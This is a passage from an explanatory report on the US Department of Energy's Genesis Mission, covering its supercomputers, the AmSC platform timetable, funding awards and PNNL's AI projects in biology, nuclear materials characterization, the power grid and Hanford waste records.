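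The approach assumes that most workflows consist of a few recurring patterns. If so, the team can learn from a modest set of examples. Workflows with unusual patterns would be harder to predict, and AI agents that create new steps as they run may often produce such patterns. PORTUS is still exploratory, so its promised gains in speed are targets.

### The new supercomputers

The mission's flagship machines are at Oak Ridge and Argonne. Oak Ridge has Lux, which entered the Top500 ranking of supercomputers in November 2026, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Genesis Mission*. StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* reports that funded projects were due to start using Lux in October and that a larger system, Discovery, will follow in 2028. Argonne is due to get Equinox and Solstice, and the Department of Energy expects Solstice to be the largest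 AI supercomputer in its laboratories. Argonne said both were in early development in the summer of 2026.

PNNL depends on other laboratories for the largest training runs, so it has a practical reason to make shared access work. The leaders of the mission's infrastructure and data pillars come from Oak Ridge, Sandia and Berkeley Lab, not PNNL. PNNL influences the Platform through models, software and cloud connections.

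### The timetable and what DOE had delivered

Trump's order gave DOE 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to demonstrate an initial operating capability. AmSC set its own milestones, and Bremer's slides outline a plan for three fiscal years, each ending on 30 September.

| Due | Goal | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | One login for several supercomputer centres | AmSC |
| March 2026 | Two or three science teams find data, move them and adapt a model | AmSC |
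| June 2026 | AI agents find data, then train and use models across laboratories and clouds | AmSC |
| 21 August 2026 | An initial operating capability | Executive order |
| September 2026 | A first version linking AmSC's partners and cloud providers | AmSC |
| Fiscal 2026 | Automation, with hundreds of agents working together | Bremer |
| Fiscal 2027 | Closed-loop autonomy, in which agents use each result to plan the next step | Bremer |
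| Fiscal 2028 | Facilities that AI agents run and improve | Bremer |

Bremer expects the first measurable improvements in productivity at scale in fiscal 2027, so the plan includes no commitment to achieve any by December 2026. The later dates are better read as ambitions than as an engineering schedule. For fiscal 2028, he lists a doubling of scientific productivity, which DOE's public goal is to achieve within a decade, and "Expansion of scale", which still has the note "better define this" beside it.

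AmSC partly met its early milestones. In January 2026, people with Oak Ridge or ESnet accounts could log in, and staff had a working prototype of the catalogue, but the user dashboard was only a mock-up. In April, Bard still marked computing across DOE sites and commercial clouds as "Work in Progress".

DOE presented the Platform at a summit in Washington on 22 July. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that the audience saw a pre-recorded video after several delays. The video showed the single login and a Model Access Gateway, which lets users choose a leading AI model and start work without waiting for a purchase to go through. A month earlier, NNSA (2026) had called Aires Tide, a test flight vehicle designed with AI, the "first tangible demonstration of the platform".

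Both events came before the August deadline, and DOE could reasonably cite either as an initial capability. Neither shows how well the system works for an ordinary researcher. The website for DOE's American Science Cloud (AmSC) still described "early prototypes" that summer and what the system would do "once deployed".

For the mission's first anniversary in November, the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) listed 297 research projects at 369 institutions and the launch of Lux. DOE also organised a hackathon to give each newly funded team a "strong starting point" for connecting its work to the Platform, which suggests many teams had not yet connected it. By December 2026, DOE had a supercomputer, a shared login, a way to access commercial models and working prototypes. It had not published figures on how many people used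 them, and no one had publicly confirmed that AmSC had finished the linked system due in September.

### Obstacles

At a conference in January 2026, federal technology leaders said they were in the "storming phase", a term from management theory for the period when a new team argues over roles and methods. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal AI Enters a 'Storming Phase' Under the Genesis Mission* (2026), Scott Godwin, who directs PNNL's Center for Continuum Computing, described the problem at PNNL, which has more than 500 separate computing environments with different staff, procedures and security classifications. The Genesis Mission faces the same problem across 17 laboratories. Godwin asked how the laboratories could move fast "without compromising trust".

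Bard attributes many of the problems with a shared login to policy and governance, since the laboratories must agree to accept one another's identity checks. Tourassi told FedScoop that the single login was an administrative challenge as well as a technical one. The laboratories also began with unequal access to commercial language models, which the Model Access Gateway should help to even out.

Preparing data remains slow and expensive. Gil told Wilkinson in November 2026 that making existing datasets AI-ready still required "a huge amount of effort" and that a lack of funding was limiting the mission. Congress had not passed a budget for fiscal 2027. Both chambers had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft proposed up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices.

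Classified and company data are harder to share than open data. DOE intends the Platform to cover both open and classified systems, according to its *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, but Monga describes AmSC as the Platform's foundation for open science. AmSC's approach to sensitive data is to use separate secure areas, where a researcher would need permission to see the data and would have to use a machine approved for those data.

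Using company data also requires a contract. By April 2026, DOE had approved a standard agreement for projects that are not open, an addendum on the use of sensitive data and a one-page confidentiality agreement for early talks. ModCon was still waiting for general approval of its rules for protecting project data. These documents can shorten negotiations, but they don't make the data public. Restrictions on the data can extend to the trained model, because a model sometimes reveals details of its training data. If a manufacturer added its production records to PNNL's fuel-cell data, PNNL might be able to train a better model but not to publish it.

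## PNNL's research projects in biology, nuclear materials and the power grid

In February 2026, PNNL (2026) gave three examples of its work in the Genesis Mission: a network of automated biology laboratories, a system for examining nuclear materials, and an AI model of the US power grid. PNNL leads the nuclear work, co-leads the biology network, and is one of nine laboratories building the grid model. It gave a numerical target for results only in the nuclear work.

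### Biology

Microbes can make fuels, chemicals and materials, and PNNL hopes they might one day help recover critical minerals from seawater. Finding or engineering a microbe for such a job takes many experiments, because scientists cannot reliably predict what a microbe will do from its genes alone. Prediction is even harder in mixed communities, where species feed one another and compete.

DOE is funding the Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL) to speed up those experiments. In an autonomous laboratory, robots run experiments and AI chooses the next one. OPAL will connect four national laboratories so that each can learn from the others' results. Douglas Mans is PNNL's contact for the project.

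PNNL already has a machine for automating experiments on microbes that live without oxygen, the Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform (AMP2). Air harms many of these microbes, so people usually have to handle them in sealed chambers, which slows manual experiments. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, notes that PNNL worked with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to automate such experiments. AMP2 was in place at a user facility on PNNL's campus by February 2026, but PNNL's announcement included no figures on its speed or results.

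The AI models come from FAMOUS (Foundational AI Models for Optimizing and Understanding Biological Systems), one of ModCon's seed teams. PNNL lists Chris Oehmen as its contact for this work. His group is building language models for DNA from whole communities of microbes and for output from mass spectrometers. These instruments weigh the molecules in a sample and produce a pattern of peaks. Scientists often identify molecules by comparing the peaks with a library of known patterns, but this method fails when a molecule is not in the library.

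The FAMOUS partners plan to train these models jointly with others, so that a scientist can ask about peaks and get an answer about genes or proteins. For example, if a culture unexpectedly started making a useful acid, the spectrometer would show new peaks, and the combined model would predict which genes were responsible. Robots could then grow strains without those genes. If the peaks disappeared, the prediction was probably right. Either way, the result would become new training data.

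Oehmen also wants AI to pursue several goals at once. For example, one set of conditions might double a population every two hours but fail if the temperature drifts by a degree, while another might take two and a half hours but tolerate a drift of five degrees. Optimizing only for speed would lead to the fragile option, although a factory would probably prefer the stable one.

PNNL has not set a numerical goal for OPAL, AMP2 or FAMOUS. Oehmen says the point is "to do better experiments", so counting experiments would not be enough. A fairer test would compare how often the models' and specialists' suggestions about genes prove correct, given the same data and the same number of experiments.

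### Nuclear materials

NNSA is modernising the US nuclear weapons stockpile and wants to manufacture materials using faster, more efficient methods. But it first has to show that the new materials behave the same way as the old ones. Aaron Luttman, senior advisor to PNNL's project, says this work is too slow.

The project, called Autonomous Characterization of Materials Across Scales (ACMAS), builds on PNNL's experience with uranium and plutonium, which goes back to the Manhattan Project. Its data come from scanning electron microscopes, which sweep a beam of electrons over a sample and reveal details too small for an ordinary microscope. At high magnification, each image shows only a small area. Covering a sample one centimetre square with images a tenth of a millimetre wide would take 10,000 of them.

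PNNL wants AI agents to run the microscopes with little or no human help. The agents will image a large area, analyse the results, decide where to collect more data and repeat the process. For example, they might spot a cluster of unusual grains in a coarse image and return to measure it at higher magnification. But agents looking for familiar features could miss a rare defect elsewhere. PNNL could check for this by imaging some areas at random and asking specialists to examine the same samples.

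In the previous three years, PNNL had processed fewer than 10 samples of one of its most important uranium alloys. Luttman expects it to analyse 10 every three months by the end of the project. That rate would produce 120 analyses in three years, a more than twelvefold increase. The target covers only one alloy, and the increase would be about one order of magnitude, whereas Luttman says the stockpile needs "orders-of-magnitude faster speeds".

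The microscope may not be the only bottleneck, because staff also have to obtain, cut and polish each sample under strict safety rules. If they handle samples one at a time, even instant imaging and analysis would give a twelvefold gain only if the other steps now take less than about 8% of the total time. Otherwise, PNNL would also have to speed up preparation or work on several samples at once. The target does not cover accuracy, but faster analysis is useful to NNSA only if it is at least as reliable as the present method.

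### The power grid

Grid operators must balance supply and demand at every moment, often relying on their own experience and limited data. Marcelo Elizondo, a technical lead at PNNL, says they can have as little as three hours to make important decisions in market operations.

The National Laboratory of the Rockies leads a seed team that is building a foundation model to help them, with Argonne and Oak Ridge as co-leads. The team plans to assemble more than 200 terabytes of public and company-owned data, including control data, records of past failures and stress test results. PNNL is helping to combine physical simulations with AI training. It also works on cybersecurity and on making the model's outputs easier to explain.

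A common way to build physics into a model is to add a second term to the error that training tries to reduce:

*L* = *L*(data) + *λL*(physics)

The first term measures how far the model's predictions are from the recorded values. The second measures how badly the predictions break physical laws, and *λ* sets its weight. Suppose a model predicts that 500 megawatts flow into a substation and 520 flow out, although nothing there generates power. Each figure may be close to its recorded value, but the second term penalises the impossible extra 20 megawatts.

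What the data covers matters more than how much there is. Major blackouts are rare, so most of the 200 terabytes could describe ordinary days, from which the model would learn little about emergencies. Simulated stress tests can supply more examples, but they reproduce any errors in the simulator.

Grid operators will test how well the model supports planning, forecasting and decisions. PNNL has not published a pass mark for those tests. DOE's wider goals for the grid, as summarised by the Institute for Progress, are to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve electricity cost and reliability by at least 10%. In Elizondo's example, meeting the speed goal would cut three hours to between two and nine minutes. Researchers could measure that in a trial, but they would find it much harder to attribute lower electricity costs to a model, because costs also depend on fuel prices, weather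 and new power lines.

PNNL contributes to four other seed projects: critical mineral supply chains, microchip design, quantum algorithms, and AI that writes and improves scientific software.

### The 2026 funding competition

The grid goals come from the 26 national challenges that DOE published in February 2026. The challenges also include fusion, autonomous laboratories, cheaper buildings, nuclear cleanup and digitising old nuclear records. DOE then offered $293 million for research on them. Phase I awards are $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and Phase II awards are $6 million to $15 million over three years. Each Phase II team has to include a national laboratory, a company and a university or other non-profit organisation.

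On 22 July, DOE selected 278 projects, 87 of them led by national laboratories. PNNL (2026) reports leading 16 and partnering on 26. No other laboratory leads as many, according to DOE's *GM RFA Awards List* (2026). Berkeley Lab leads 13 and Lawrence Livermore 10.

PNNL's lead is much narrower when partnerships are included. The table combines PNNL's July count with figures from Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Department of Energy selects ORNL to lead nine Genesis Mission projects*, Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026) and Sandia Lab News' *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects*. Brookhaven's figures include awards added in October.

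| Laboratory | Projects led | Projects joined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNNL | 16 | 26 | 42 |
| Oak Ridge | 9 | 32 | 41 |
| Brookhaven | 7 | 30 | 37 |
| Sandia | 6 | 17 | 23 |

In October, DOE announced 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six more Phase I awards. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a total of 297 projects, one more than the announced awards add up to. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

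PNNL now lists 45 Phase I and three Phase II projects, and still leads 16 of them. The three extra Phase I projects belong to Oregon State University, Vanderbilt University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and were probably among the six that DOE added in October. PNNL takes part in 48 of the 297 projects, or about one in six, and leads about one in 19.

Other institutions lead all three of PNNL's Phase II projects. Argonne leads AI4HPC, which develops AI tools for maintaining scientific software. The University of California, Irvine, leads MAESTRO, a set of AI agents for geothermal energy, and Berkeley Lab leads MOAT-Core, which applies AI to particle accelerators.

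These counts are a poor guide to funding. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* notes that DOE did not publish a total for the July awards. At the advertised award sizes, PNNL's 16 awards would be worth $8 million to $12 million, before subtracting any share for partners. A single Phase II award can be worth more than that. DOE's largest July award, for nuclear energy, is $60 million over three years. It appears to be Prometheus, an Idaho National Laboratory project that Penn State identifies as the first Phase II award.

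Selection does not guarantee payment. In *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), the Department of Energy reserved the right to cancel a selection during negotiations.

### A tool for Hanford's waste records

One of PNNL's 16 awards funds WasteCHAT, a project led by Matt Asmussen. It concerns Hanford, the former plutonium production site next to Richland, where radioactive waste is stored in underground tanks. Cleanup decisions depend on decades of measurements and operating records, and on specialists who know how to interpret them. DOE risks losing that knowledge as the specialists leave.

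Asmussen's team will start with two sets of documents. The Best Basis Inventory and its supporting records contain estimates of what is in each tank. The other set consists of safety analysis reports. WasteCHAT will use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up relevant documents before it answers:

1. The team converts the records into consistent text and divides them into short passages. It labels each with details such as the date, the tank and the history of the sample, and specialists check the labels.
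2. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. When an engineer asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and finds the closest passages.
4. The language model writes an answer based on those passages and cites them.

The labels are essential. Suppose a 1995 record lists 200 tonnes of sodium in a tank, and a 2015 record lists 150 tonnes because workers had pumped out some liquid. The search software would treat the two passages as almost identical. Without the dates, the model could easily give the old figure and support it with a real citation.

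PNNL expects WasteCHAT to answer questions spanning several decades "in minutes rather than days". This goal is useful but concerns only speed. Citations let an engineer check an answer, but they do not show whether the search missed a relevant document. The team could test WasteCHAT on questions that specialists have already answered, measuring how many answers are correct and how long they take to produce and check.

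In a later phase, the team hopes to train a model for DOE's cleanup work at other sites. Asmussen also leads PNNL's work on three partner projects about waste. One of them, VITA-SCALE, tries to predict how methods for turning waste into glass will perform when engineers scale them up from a small test system to a full-size plant.

### Existing work and measurable goals

The Institute for Progress assessed the mission shortly before the July awards. It supports using AI in DOE's research but argues that the national challenges are "largely drawn from existing research projects" and that many lack clear outcomes. It wants DOE to choose fewer challenges and define results that Congress can check, pointing out that the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26". It acknowledges that some challenges have numerical targets, including those for the grid and for nuclear energy, where DOE aims to at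 least halve development times and operating costs.

PNNL's projects support the claim about existing work. ACMAS is part of a long-running NNSA programme. PNNL commissioned AMP2 within three months of Trump's order, so planning almost certainly began before the order. MOAT-Core grew out of a seed team that started in autumn 2025. Elizondo also leads a Phase I project, SwiftFlow-EMT, which will use tools from the grid seed team to speed up studies of very fast electrical disturbances.

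Gil, the mission's director, presents this as a strength. He said in October that the Phase II awards were "building on extraordinary work already underway". His argument is a good one for short projects, since a team with nine months cannot spend most of them collecting data. But relying on earlier work also makes it harder to tell how much of any success is due to the Genesis Mission.

On measurable goals, PNNL's record is mixed.

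| Project | Goal | Present performance |
|---|---|---|
| ACMAS | 10 alloy samples every three months | Fewer than 10 in three years |
| Algae farming | Forecast errors at least 30% lower | PNNL's existing growth model |
| Geothermal simulation | At least 1,000 times faster by month nine | About 500 hours on one supercomputer node per scenario |
| WasteCHAT | Answers in minutes | Days |
| OPAL and FAMOUS | No numerical goal | Not given |

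Several of these goals are more precise than those of the national challenges they serve, but most measure a tool's speed, not whether it leads to better science or cheaper energy. AI4HPC has a stronger design because its researchers will perform each software task with and without their AI system under the same conditions, then compare completion rates, time, cost and the amount of human help. PNNL's project on water supplies will similarly compare its AI agents with a method that does not use them.

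DOE justifies funding so many projects by treating Phase I as a test. Teams have to evaluate whether AI speeds up their research, and the small awards limit the cost of failure. DOE can then put more money into the approaches that work. This is a reasonable way to choose among projects, but it does not reduce the number of challenges. The Institute for Progress recognises that DOE might avoid cutting challenges because laboratories and members of Congress would object if their own areas lost out.

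Phase I teams must apply for Phase II by 17 December 2026, less than five months after DOE selected most of them. PNNL's algae team plans to decide in month six, January 2027 at the earliest, whether its approach is working, and to confirm the results in month nine, April at the earliest. Unless DOE waits for those results, it will award the larger Phase II grants based on proposals and early findings.
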